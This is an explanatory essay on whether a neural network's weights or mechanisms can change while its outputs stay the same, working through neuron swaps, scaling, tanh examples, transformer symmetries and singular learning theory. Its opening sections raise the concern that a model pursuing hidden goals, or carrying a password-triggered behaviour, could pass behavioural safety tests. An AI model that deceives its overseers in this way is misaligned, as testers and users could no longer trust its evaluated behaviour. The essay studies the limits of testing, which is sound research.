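# Can a model change internally without changing its input-output behaviour, and what does that mean for behavioural safety testing?

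## What is being claimed, and what counts as the same behaviour?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Software turns an input, such as a typed question, into numbers, which pass through the network layer by layer. Each unit (or "neuron") in a layer multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. The resulting number, called the neuron's activation, goes to the next layer. A language model's final output is a list of probabilities, one for each word or piece of a word that might come next. Software writes a reply by repeatedly drawing from such lists.

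A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how bad the prediction was, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have helped, and adjusts all the weights slightly at once. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The measure of how bad a prediction was is called the loss. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the word that came next. A developer can only compute the average loss over a finite set of text. Theorists often reason instead about the population loss, the unobservable average over the whole distribution the text comes from.

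Before release, developers check what the finished model does. A behavioural evaluation, or black-box test, sends inputs to the model and judges only the outputs. Suppose a tester writes 1,000 requests like "write a text message that will trick my grandmother into giving me her bank password", sends them to a model, and counts the replies that give no harmful help. The tester has set the pass mark at 980. The model gives 988 such replies, so it passes.

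Real tests look a lot like this. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29) for Claude Opus 4.1 on requests that break the company's usage policy. These tests were single-turn (one user query and one response) and in English only. In July 2026 Anthropic was still reporting this kind of result for Claude Opus 5, alongside tests with several turns of conversation.

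### The claim

One version of the claim comes from Nathan Labenz's introduction to *Embryology of AI*, a 2025 episode of his podcast *Cognitive Revolution* in which he interviews Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, founders of the AI safety nonprofit Timaeus. Every possible setting of a network's weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Labenz says a model can move in some directions in this space "without changing its external behavior or loss score". Sometimes the move changes the model's internal circuitry (the groups of neurons and connections that carry out particular parts of the computation), and then "the model might behave very differently in novel situations". He worries that a model that is friendly because it shares human values could act just like one that has learned to please people while pursuing goals of its own, and he thinks there is currently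 no reliable way to tell them apart.

The claim that a model can change internally, keep the same "external behavior" and still act differently in a novel situation can't be literally true. As long as its weights stay fixed, a language model is a fixed function from inputs to probabilities, and a novel situation reaches it only as input. That input includes the earlier conversation, documents, web search results and any notes the model wrote for itself. If the old and new weights give the same output on every input, they also give the same output in the novel situation. So either "external behavior" has to mean something less than behaviour on every input, or something else has to change before the difference can show. The obvious candidate is the weights, which developers often alter after testing by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data).

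Hoogland's remarks in the interview mostly avoid this trouble because he makes two separate claims. While explaining the loss landscape, which is the loss pictured as a height above each point in the space of weights, he says that one can change a model's implementation without changing the function it implements. Much later, he worries that a model might learn either of two algorithms that look identical from the training data, only one of which generalises in a way people like. Changing a function's implementation leaves every output the same, so it doesn't directly lead to misbehaviour. But two algorithms that match on the training data may be different functions that give the same outputs on every input anyone has checked.

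The worry that different algorithms can produce the same behaviour matters most for safety. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) start from it in *You Are What You Eat* when they argue that standard testing is not enough. Hoogland had earlier raised the practical question in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (Filan, 2024), asking whether we can understand when an evaluation benchmark will predict what a model does in deployment.

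The mathematics behind this is singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which different weights can give the same function. Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators developed it over some twenty years. Alignment researchers took it up around 2023, after one of them asked Daniel Murfet how it might apply to their problem. Murfet told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that he had at first answered that he didn't think it was useful.

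### Three grades of sameness

Much of the confusion goes away once "the same behaviour" has a definite meaning. There are at least three candidates, from weakest to strongest.

1. Equal scores on a test set. Two models each decline 988 of the 1,000 scam requests. They may have failed on a different twelve, and the score says nothing about request 1,001.
2. Equal outputs across the tested distribution. Two models give the same probabilities on any English request that the testers could have drawn, including the ones they never got round to. When the request comes in Welsh, one model declines and the other writes the message.
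3. Equal outputs on every input. One model is a copy of the other in which two neurons have swapped places and kept all their connections. The two agree in English, in Welsh and on random strings of punctuation.

"Outputs" here means the model's probabilities, not the text of a particular reply. The same model can give two different replies to the same prompt because the software samples at random, and this shouldn't count as a change in the model.

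Equality on every input is functional equivalence, and it has a short exact definition. Write $P_w(\cdot \mid x)$ for the probabilities that a network with weights $w$ gives on input $x$. Two settings of the weights, $w$ and $w'$, are functionally equivalent when

$$P_w(\cdot \mid x) = P_{w'}(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026) use essentially this definition in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*. They add that their results still hold if models are only equal "almost everywhere", which means ignoring any set of inputs that has probability zero under the input distribution. This looser version is enough for bounding how well a model predicts on data from that distribution, which is their purpose. It might not be enough for a safety tester, because two models can be equal almost everywhere and still differ on inputs that matter for safety but that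 the distribution never produces, such as Welsh text or a password that switches on bad behaviour.

Equal loss is weaker again, and it's easy to slide from equal behaviour to equal loss without noticing. The average loss on $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$, is

$$\hat{L}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(P_w(\cdot \mid x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The weights enter this formula only through the probabilities $P_w$. So functionally equivalent weights have the same loss on any set of data whatever, and the same population loss as well, which Honavar and colleagues prove as a lemma. The converse fails. A model that is a little better at French and a little worse at computer code than another can easily end up with the same average. In conversation with Filan, Murfet defines a degeneracy as a way of varying the weights so that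 the input-output map doesn't change, and a moment later he is talking about varying them without changing the loss. Often this is harmless. At the very bottom of the landscape, where a model's probabilities match the true frequencies in the data exactly, any other weights with the same population loss (for the usual loss of language models) must give the same probabilities on practically everything the distribution produces. Higher up, where real language models sit, equal loss guarantees much less. And even at the bottom nothing follows about inputs from outside the distribution.

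The grades also differ in how we can know that they hold. Running the test settles whether two scores are equal. Sampling can provide evidence of agreement across a distribution, and more samples give better evidence, but never a proof. Testing will not establish agreement on every input for anything the size of a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about $10^{470}$ possible inputs of just 100 pieces. Labenz raises this problem in the interview. He objects that it isn't enough to take five inputs, change a parameter and see that the outputs stay the same, and asks how anybody knows that these directions exist. Murfet replies that in simple enough networks one can work it out mathematically on paper, and that some cases follow from the way the network is built. In practice, then, only somebody who can inspect the weights can establish the strongest kind of behavioural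 sameness.

Two models are test-equivalent if they agree on every input the testers tried, whether or not they agree on others. A behavioural evaluation can directly show at most this, and it usually shows only that the models' scores are close.

### Changed weights and changed mechanisms

The word "internally" is also ambiguous. Any change in the weights is internal, but many such changes interest no one.

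In the swapped-neuron example, a layer has two neurons, A and B. Swapping them means exchanging the weights that lead into A with those that lead into B, then doing the same with the weights that lead out. Many numbers in the stored model file change, but the next layer receives the same values from the same two calculations and adds them up in a different order. This changes the weights but not the mechanism, so it would be misleading to call it a hidden change in the model.

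A model's mechanism changes when it computes its outputs in a different way. For example, to add up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$, one program might go through them one at a time and keep a running total, while another calculates $n(n+1)/2$. The two programs give the same answer for every $n$ but compute it differently. Whether two computations count as the same depends on how finely one describes them, so the line is harder to draw for mechanisms than for outputs, although some cases are clear.

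Neural networks can differ in this way too. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct two very small networks of noisy on-off units. One has feedback loops, and the input's influence reaches the output through every other unit. The other is a simple chain, with a single path from input to output. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output exactly two steps later, both networks give the same output probabilities, so no number of such trials can distinguish them. Reading one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials. The outputs match only at that delay, and the researchers designed the pair to match. The example proves that such pairs exist, but it doesn't show whether training ever turns one into the other.

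He and colleagues also give an example with trained networks, whose behaviour is the same only in a weaker sense. They trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s so far in a sequence of 0s and 1s is odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find out which neurons carry the answer, they copied the activations of a chosen set of neurons from a run on one sequence into a run on another, and checked whether the output followed the copied values. The smallest set for which this worked more than 90% of the time had two neurons in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. So networks with equal accuracy can use different mechanisms. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the 30 networks compute the same function. They might differ on much longer sequences, for example, or in how confident they are.

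The claim from the interview raises two questions that need different evidence. The first is whether two settings of the weights that give the same output on every input can still differ in a way that matters, for instance when a developer fine-tunes the model after it has passed its tests. No output can reveal the difference while the weights stay fixed. The second question is how differently two models can behave on untested inputs if they agree only on the tests, since they may already be different functions.

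## How can a network's weights change while every output stays the same?

Consider a network with one input number, two hidden neurons (neurons between the input and the output) and one output number. Both neurons use a rule called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero. Neuron A multiplies the input by 2, applies the rule and sends the result on with an outgoing weight of 3. Neuron B has an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 5. The network computes

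$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

so an input of 4 gives 24, and an input of −2 gives 10.

### Swapping, scaling and mixing neurons

Swapping two neurons, as before, only reorders a sum, so the 10! = 3,628,800 orderings of a layer of ten neurons all compute the same function. Each ordering is a separate point in the space of weights, and the points between them usually compute different functions. For example, halfway between the two orderings of the small network, both neurons have an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 4, so an input of 4 gives 16 instead of 24.

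Scaling, by contrast, can change the weights gradually. Suppose we multiply A's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, giving 20 and 0.3. For an input of 4, the neuron now computes 80 instead of 8, but 0.3 × 80 is still 24. For negative inputs it still gives zero. Any positive factor works, even 1.001, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ whenever $c$ is positive. (If the neuron adds a constant, called a bias, before applying ReLU, the bias must be multiplied by the same factor.) A's two weights can therefore move along the curve where their product is 6.

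Networks whose neurons apply no rule at all have much more freedom. In a two-layer linear network, a matrix $W_1$ turns the input into hidden activations and a matrix $W_2$ turns those into the output, so the output is $W_2W_1x$. Choose any invertible matrix $A$, replace $W_1$ by $AW_1$ and replace $W_2$ by $W_2A^{-1}$. The new product is $W_2A^{-1}AW_1$, which equals $W_2W_1$. For example, take

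$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad A = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input (1, 1), the hidden activations are 3 and 1, and the output is their sum, 4. After the change, the activations are 4 and 1, but the outgoing weights are now 1 and 0, so the output is still 4. The second neuron used to supply a quarter of this output and now supplies none.

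Swaps and scalings are special cases of $A$. For a network with eight weights, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are both 2 × 2 matrices, *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) gives four independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the output: stretching the first hidden neuron, stretching the second, stretching the pair along a diagonal, and rotating them into each other.

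Most of this freedom disappears if a ReLU sits between the layers. The input (5, −1) gives hidden values of 3 and −1, which the ReLU turns into 3 and 0, so the output is 3. With the mixed weights, the hidden values are 2 and −1, and the output is 2. Only swaps and positive scalings still preserve the output for every input.

### A two-neuron example in full

Older networks often use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that maps every number to a value between −1 and 1. Multiplying a tanh neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 can change the network's output, since tanh(1) is about 0.76 while a tenth of tanh(10) is about 0.1. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of all the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the output the same.

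Suppose a network with two such neurons,

$$f(x) = a_1\tanh(b_1x) + a_2\tanh(b_2x),$$

has to reproduce the function tanh(x) exactly. One neuron with both weights equal to 1 would be enough, so the other is spare. There are three kinds of solution, where $t$ can be any number:

| What the neurons do | Weights $(a_1, b_1, a_2, b_2)$ | Copies under swaps and sign flips |
|---|---|---|
| Both compute tanh(x) and split the outgoing weight | $(1-t,\ 1,\ t,\ 1)$ | 4 |
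| Neuron 1 does everything; neuron 2 has no outgoing weight | $(1,\ 1,\ 0,\ t)$ | 4 |
| Neuron 1 does everything; neuron 2 has no incoming weight | $(1,\ 1,\ t,\ 0)$ | 4 |

No other weights produce the same outputs, because tanh curves of different steepness can't cancel each other out. The split can include a negative weight. For example, weights of (−4, 1, 5, 1) give −4 tanh(x) + 5 tanh(x), which is still tanh(x).

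So the solutions form twelve straight lines in a four-dimensional space. If neuron 1 is fixed at $a_1 = b_1 = 1$, neuron 2 must contribute nothing, which happens exactly when $a_2 = 0$ or $b_2 = 0$. On a graph with $a_2$ and $b_2$ as its axes, these solutions are the two axes, which cross at the origin. A crossing like this is one kind of singularity. The line with $a_2 = 0$ also meets two of the lines on which both neurons can contribute. At $b_2 = 1$ it meets the line with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and $a_1 + a_2 = 1$, and at $b_2 = -1$ it meets that line's sign-flipped copy, with $b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = -1$ and $a_1 - a_2 = 1$.

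These junctions make it possible to swap the neurons gradually. Start at (1, 1, 0, 0), with neuron 2 blank.

1. Raise $b_2$ from 0 to 1. Neuron 2 now computes tanh(x), but its outgoing weight is zero, so the output doesn't change.
2. Move the outgoing weight across, lowering $a_1$ from 1 to 0 while raising $a_2$ from 0 to 1.
3. Lower $b_1$ from 1 to 0. Neuron 1 is now blank, and the weights are (0, 0, 1, 1).

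The output was tanh(x) all the way. Similar routes lead to the sign-flipped solutions, and all twelve lines turn out to be connected.

If the target is tanh(x) + tanh(2x), the network needs both neurons. Exactly eight settings of the weights produce this function (two orderings of the neurons, times two choices of sign for each neuron), and any small change to one of these settings changes the function.

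### Why continuous movement needs spare parts

Héctor Sussmann proved the general version of this contrast in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the theorem and takes up the case it left open. The networks in question have $h$ hidden neurons with biases, and compute

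$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{h} a_i\tanh(b_ix + c_i).$$

A setting of the weights is reducible if a network with fewer hidden neurons could compute the same function. This happens in exactly four situations:

- a neuron has no outgoing weight ($a_i = 0$);
- a neuron has no incoming weight ($b_i = 0$), so it only adds a constant, which the output bias $d$ could supply;
- two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias;
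- two neurons have opposite incoming weights and biases.

Sussmann showed that if none of these holds, the only equivalent settings come from swapping neurons and flipping signs. There are $2^h \times h!$ of these settings, about 3.7 billion for ten neurons, and each is an isolated point. Fefferman and Markel (1993) extended the result to tanh networks with any number of layers in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. They proved that complete knowledge of such a network's outputs determines its architecture and weights, under conditions that rule out zero weights and several kinds of coincidence between neurons. So in typical tanh networks, the only weight changes that leave every output the same are swaps and sign flips, which amount to relabelling.

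For reducible networks, by contrast, Farrugia-Roberts proved that any two equivalent settings are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function never changes. Seven segments are always enough if half the neurons could compute the function. The proof repeatedly uses the three-step move from the two-neuron example, with a blank neuron as temporary storage.

Beyond swapping, a network can replace the method it uses to compute a function without changing its output at any point. Suppose half of a layer's neurons compute the right function $f$ by one method, while the other half sit idle with outgoing weights of zero. The idle half's incoming weights could change freely until those neurons were ready to compute $f$ by a different method. Gradually shifting the outgoing weights from the old half to the new one, as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, would then give an output of $(1-t)f(x)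 + t f(x)$, which equals $f(x)$ at every stage. This requires enough neurons to hold both methods at once, and the second method must match the first on every input. The algebra doesn't imply that training would follow this path.

This also requires a reducible network, and the chance of getting one by picking weights at random is zero. Farrugia-Roberts gives two reasons why reducible networks still matter. First, training doesn't pick weights at random, and it may tend towards simple solutions with spare neurons. Second, a network close to a reducible one may have directions in weight space along which its loss hardly changes. How often training produces such networks is an empirical question that he left for later work.

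This may not carry over directly to ReLU networks, because a ReLU neuron with nonzero weights can always move continuously along its scaling curve, whether or not it is redundant. Scaling changes only the size of the neuron's weights and activation. The neuron still switches on for the same inputs and makes the same contribution to the next layer, so moving along the curve doesn't create a new mechanism.

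### What the hidden layer can look like

Swapping and scaling leave a hidden layer recognisable. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked how unrecognisable it could become. They studied two-layer linear networks because these are simple enough to solve completely, and derived a formula for every pair of weight matrices that achieves the lowest possible squared error on a set of training data:

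$$W_1 = Q\sqrt{S}\,V^\top + \Gamma_1P_i + \Gamma_2P_u, \qquad W_2 = U\sqrt{S}\,Q^{+} + \Psi + \Gamma_3(I - HH^{+}).$$

The first term in each equation performs the task. $USV^\top$ is the least-squares solution, split into separate channels with strengths $S$. $Q$ is any matrix with independent columns, and its pseudo-inverse $Q^+$ undoes it, much as $A^{-1}$ undid $A$ above. The other terms describe what else the network can do without increasing its training error. $\Gamma_1$ carries parts of the training inputs that are irrelevant to the task into the hidden layer, and $\Psi$ cancels their effect on the output. $\Gamma_2$ responds to input directions that never occurred in training. $\Gamma_3$ connects the output to hidden directions that no training input activates. The three $\Gamma$ matrices are arbitrary, except that $\Gamma_1$ must satisfy a condition that makes the cancellation possible.

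Because of $\Gamma_2$ and $\Gamma_3$, two perfect solutions may agree only on the training inputs. For example, if every training input has a zero in its last position, the training data don't determine how the network responds to a one there. Braun and colleagues identify three smaller classes of solutions, and for each we should check whether its members agree on every input.

| Class of solution | Extra requirement | Members agree on | Similarities in the hidden layer |
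|---|---|---|---|
| General | None | Training inputs | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Smallest overall map $W_2W_1$ | Every input | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | Smallest hidden activations and outgoing weights | Training inputs | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | Smallest weights | Every input | Fixed by the training data |

The last column is about how similar the hidden activations are for each pair of training inputs. Neuroscientists often use these similarities to compare brains with artificial networks. Braun and colleagues call a representation task-specific when the training data determine all of its similarities, and task-agnostic when the similarities depend on which solution the network has.

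In one of the paper's demonstrations, a network with four inputs, seven hidden neurons and three outputs takes a random walk of 500 small steps among its minimum-representation-norm solutions. The weights and hidden activations change a lot, while the outputs on the three training examples stay constant. Those examples leave one of the four input directions unobserved, and the walk changes the weights in that direction too, so the networks along it are test-equivalent but may disagree on a new input.

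Braun and colleagues studied a network that learned to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories (alive, a plant and so on). It has 16 hidden neurons, so its activations for all the items form a 16 × 16 grid. They found a least-squares solution in which this grid is a picture of an elephant. Because the 16 random input vectors span all 16 input dimensions, the elephant network gives the same output on every input as a network with an ordinary-looking hidden layer. But the similarities between its activations for different items follow the picture, so an observer can't learn anything about the hierarchy from them.

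This makes it harder to infer what a network does from its activations. In further random walks, the researchers fitted a linear decoder (a simple formula that computes the answer from the hidden activations) at the start and kept using it. Its error rose rapidly as the weights changed, although the networks still solved the task perfectly. The researchers also tried predicting one network's activations from another's. How well this worked depended more on which classes of solution the two networks came from than on whether they computed the same function.

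### Which kinds of noise rule out the elephant?

Trained networks don't usually contain elephants, and Braun and colleagues looked for a pressure that would explain why. Good performance on new data isn't enough: among the solutions with the lowest error on a second dataset there are still task-agnostic ones. Robustness to noisy inputs isn't enough either. If random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs each input, the expected loss is

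$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2 + \text{constant},$$

where the double bars mean the sum of the squared entries. The weights enter only through their product. Input noise therefore favours a small overall map, but it cannot distinguish an elephant from any other way of splitting that map into two layers.

Noise in the weights can. With $P$ training examples collected in a matrix $X$, and with suitably scaled noise, the expected loss becomes

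$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 + \text{constant}\right).$$

Now large hidden activations and large outgoing weights both increase the loss. In the ReLU neuron from the beginning, with weights of 2 and 3 and an input of 4, an error of 0.1 in the outgoing weight shifts the output by 0.8. After scaling the weights to 20 and 0.3, the same error shifts it by 8. The solutions that minimise this loss are exactly those with the minimum representation norm, so robustness to noise in the weights forces a task-specific representation, but not one particular setting of the weights, because one can still rotate or reflect the hidden layer.

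These theorems are about linear networks. To test whether similar results hold in nonlinear networks, Braun and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They rearranged the activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted digit for any image in the training set. This is much weaker than functional equivalence, because the confidence scores might have fallen or the predictions might have changed on new images.

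They also made changes that preserve the function exactly: rescaling neurons, adding neurons with random incoming weights and no outgoing weights, and duplicating neurons while halving the outgoing weights. (The last two are the spare-neuron branches of the tanh example again.) These changes alone were enough to make the hidden similarities task-agnostic. Input noise harmed the altered networks no more than the originals, but weight noise raised their test error faster. The network with duplicated neurons was the least affected of the three because its noise partly averages out. A fourth alteration changed only how the network responds to input directions absent from the training data, so it preserves outputs only on inputs like that data. Weight noise made no difference to this network, but noisy inputs, which can contain those directions, did damage, which fits the linear theory.

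The ReLU results therefore support the same conclusions in small networks, but they don't provide a complete list of solutions. Researchers found all the elephants by deliberately searching for them. The analysis describes which solutions exist, without assuming anything about how training arrives at one of them.

### What carries over to transformers

Modern language models are transformers, which combine ordinary layers of neurons with attention layers. Each attention layer contains several units called heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for one position and a list called a key for another. The product of the two determines how much attention the first position pays to the second. Since only the product matters, doubling all of a head's queries and halving its keys changes nothing in the rest of the computation.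 For example, a query of 6 and a key of 2 have a product of 12, as do a query of 12 and a key of 1.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) tested scalings like this on real models, including two sizes of GPT-2 and a Llama-style model with 1.1 billion weights. No predicted label changed in the image and text classifiers. In the language models, the most likely next token almost always stayed the same; the worst case was one layer of GPT-2-large, where rounding errors changed it in 0.05% of predictions. Engineers already make such changes when they compress models, for instance by evening out the sizes of weights in neighbouring layers before storing them at lower precision. Equivalent copies can still give different outputs after a later modification, as Kim found when pruning their heads.

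Scaling is the simplest case. As in the two-layer linear network, we can mix the numbers in a head's queries with any invertible matrix and undo the mixing in the keys. We can do the same with the matrices that determine what information the head picks up and how it writes that information into its output. Nguyen and Montúfar proved that, near a typical setting of the weights, a standard attention layer has no other equivalent settings, provided that the matrices have full rank and no two heads compute attention in the same way. A layer with 16 heads, each using queries of 64 numbers, therefore has 16 × 2 × 64², or 131,072, independent directions in which its weights can move without changing the layer's function.

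In many current models, the weights can change in somewhat fewer ways without affecting the output. Some models encode word order by rotating the queries and keys, which restricts how one can mix them, although Kim notes that plain scaling still works. Others share keys among several heads, so those heads have to change together.

Swapping attention heads also leaves the output unchanged, and the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this alongside the matrix changes. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out that a swap only relabels the heads, so it gives no direction in which to change the weights gradually. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) adds that one can rotate the internal state passed between layers throughout the model, as long as every layer's weights use the same rotation. The intermediate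 numbers change, but the next-token probabilities stay the same up to rounding.

After any of these changes, a head still attends to the same words and makes the same contribution, expressed in different coordinates. A more substantial change would require something else, such as spare heads and neurons or several layers changing together. Nguyen and Montúfar's list doesn't rule this out, because it covers only a single attention layer. A change that preserves a layer's function also preserves the whole model's, but a model might also keep its function while two of its layers change in ways that compensate for each other.

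Two models with identical outputs can differ only in limited ways at their last hidden layer, under certain conditions. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) shows that if two models of any architecture give identical output scores on every input, and their last hidden layers have the same width and no redundant dimensions, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final hidden states into the other's. Anything a linear decoder can read from the last layer of one model, a suitably adjusted decoder can read from the other. The elephant is consistent with this result, since it is an invertible rearrangement of a tidier hidden layer. The theorem does not cover earlier layers, where two models might arrive at the same final states by different computations.

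## What is a singularity, and how does it differ from a symmetry?

Many standard theorems of statistics assume that changing a model's adjustable numbers changes its predictions. A straight line $y = ax + b$ with random noise around it satisfies this assumption, because changing the slope $a$ or the height $b$ gives a different line. Neural networks don't satisfy it, because their predictions can stay the same when two neurons swap places, when weights are rescaled in ways that cancel out, or when the weights into an unused neuron change. Singular learning theory therefore doesn't make this assumption.

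### Regular and singular models

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, follow Watanabe in calling a model regular if it meets two conditions:

1. Different weights always give different probabilities. Statisticians call such a model identifiable.
2. Every small movement of the weights changes the probabilities at a rate above zero. The Fisher information matrix records how sensitive the probabilities are to movement in each direction, and the formal condition is that this matrix is positive definite at every setting of the weights.

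A model that breaks either condition is singular.

Either condition can fail while the other holds. If a line through the origin has slope $a^3$, the first condition holds because every value of $a$ gives a different line. The second fails at $a = 0$, where moving $a$ to 0.01 changes the slope by only a millionth. If the slope is $a^2$ instead, the first condition fails because 2 and −2 give the same line. The second still holds at both values, where a small change in $a$ changes the slope by about four times as much.

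Swapping two neurons is enough to break the first condition in a neural network. How widely the second fails depends on the network's activation function. In a tanh network with one hidden layer, the Fisher matrix is degenerate only at the reducible settings. In a ReLU network it is degenerate at all nontrivial weights, as *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) points out, because every neuron has its scaling curve. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) adds that networks of virtually any architecture are singular, and that this is a property of the model's geometry before any learning takes place.

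The failure matters for theorems about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, rather than choosing one setting. It starts with one set of probabilities (the prior) and raises or lowers them according to how well each setting predicts the data, which gives the posterior. In a regular model with plenty of data, the posterior forms a bell-shaped peak around the best weights, and four times as much data makes the peak half as wide. This theorem is known as asymptotic normality, and Murfet told Filan that it depends on both conditions.

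We can see where the proof breaks down. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, explains that near the best weights of a regular model the loss looks like a bowl, and that the volume under the resulting peak includes the factor

$$\left(\frac{2\pi}{n}\right)^{d/2}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det I}},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $d$ is the number of weights and $I$ is the Fisher matrix. If the Fisher matrix is degenerate, its determinant is zero and the formula divides by zero. The reason is simple enough. If a whole line of weights makes the same predictions, no amount of data can narrow the posterior down to one point on the line.

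### Where two lines of solutions cross

Take the tanh network with a spare neuron again, and hold the first neuron at its solution, $a_1 = b_1 = 1$. The target is tanh(x), so the network's error is whatever the second neuron adds, $a_2\tanh(b_2x)$. When $b_2$ is small, $\tanh(b_2x)$ is close to $b_2x$, and the average squared error is approximately

$$(a_2b_2)^2 \times \text{the average of } x^2.$$

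This is zero on the two crossing lines found earlier. From the origin, we can raise either weight alone and it stays zero, but raising both makes it nonzero. The origin is a singularity because we still see a cross there however far we zoom in, whereas zooming in far enough on any other point of the lines shows a single straight line.

A symmetry is a rule for changing the weights that preserves the function whatever the starting weights, whereas a singularity is a particular point in a particular set of equivalent weights.

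An even simpler network, $f(x) = abx$, shows the difference. Multiplying $a$ by any nonzero number and dividing $b$ by it never changes the output. If the target is $6x$, the solutions satisfy $ab = 6$, which is a smooth curve in two separate pieces. If the target is zero, the solutions satisfy $ab = 0$, which is two lines that cross at the origin. The network has the same scaling symmetry in both cases, but only the second solution set has a singularity, where the lines cross. The symmetry can't explain the crossing, because scaling leaves the origin fixed.

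The tanh network has no continuous symmetry, only neuron swaps and sign flips. Its lines of solutions exist only because one neuron is enough to fit the target and the network has two.

Murfet makes a similar distinction in his conversation with Filan. Filan suggests that singular learning theory is basically about symmetries, some of which hold only at certain weights. Murfet accepts this as a first approximation but says that symmetry is not a sufficient concept. He calls the generic symmetries, such as ReLU scaling, boring. They come with the architecture, and if they were the only kind, he wouldn't see much need for the theory. He is interested in how degeneracies differ between regions of weight space, which reflects different ways of modelling the data.

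He was a little less dismissive of the generic symmetries in the Cognitive Revolution interview. His example was the product of queries and keys in an attention head. He said the freedom to scale one up and the other down affects which functions that part of the network tends to learn, even though it looks trivial.

People also use the word "singularity" more loosely. Labenz's introduction treats singularities and degeneracies as the same thing, and at one point Murfet says singularities are almost synonymous with critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. The bottom of an ordinary bowl is a critical point, but it is not degenerate and nothing crosses there.

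### Measuring degeneracy by volume

Watanabe's theory measures a model's freedom near a solution by the volume of the region of weight space where the loss is within a small tolerance of the minimum, and by how fast that volume shrinks as the tolerance shrinks. Counting the directions in which the weights can move freely is ambiguous at a crossing, where they can move freely in either of two directions but not in both at once.

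We can compare three losses on the square where $x$ and $y$ both run from −1 to 1. The bowl, $x^2 + y^2$, has its minimum at a single point. The valley, $x^2$, has its minimum along a line, and the crossing, $x^2y^2$, along two lines. The points with a loss of at most 0.0001 form a disc of radius 0.01 for the bowl and a strip where $x$ is between −0.01 and 0.01 for the valley. For the crossing, this region is where $xy$ is between −0.01 and 0.01, and it covers 0.01 × (1 + ln 100), or about 5.6%, of the square.

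| Loss | Share of the square within 0.0001 | Share within 0.000001 | Learning coefficient | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, $x^2 + y^2$ | 0.008% | 0.00008% | 1 | 1 |
| Valley, $x^2$ | 1% | 0.1% | 1/2 | 1 |
| Crossing, $x^2y^2$ | 5.6% | 0.79% | 1/2 | 2 |

When the tolerance becomes 100 times smaller, the bowl's share also becomes 100 times smaller, while the valley's becomes only 10 times smaller. The bowl's share is proportional to the tolerance $\varepsilon$, and the valley's to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$. These exponents are the learning coefficients. The crossing's share shrinks about sevenfold, a little more slowly than the valley's, because it contains an extra logarithm. Watanabe showed that, under mild conditions, the volume near a minimum always follows the pattern

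$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient (LLC) by applying this formula inside a small ball around one minimum. They also describe it as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when an already small tolerance is halved. This is one bit for the bowl and half a bit for the valley. Singular learning theory calls a solution with a lower coefficient simpler because its weights need less precision.

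Murfet gave Filan the rule of thumb that if the loss near a minimum looks like a sum of squares, the learning coefficient is half the number of squares. For example, if a network has ten weights and its loss is a sum of eight squares, it has two free directions and a coefficient of 4. A regular model with $d$ weights always has $d$ squares, so its coefficient is $d/2$.

The rule doesn't cover the crossing, which is not a sum of squares in any coordinates. It also doesn't cover $x^2y^4$, an example from Lau and colleagues that has a learning coefficient of only 1/4. This function is within a tolerance of 0.0001 on 19% of the square.

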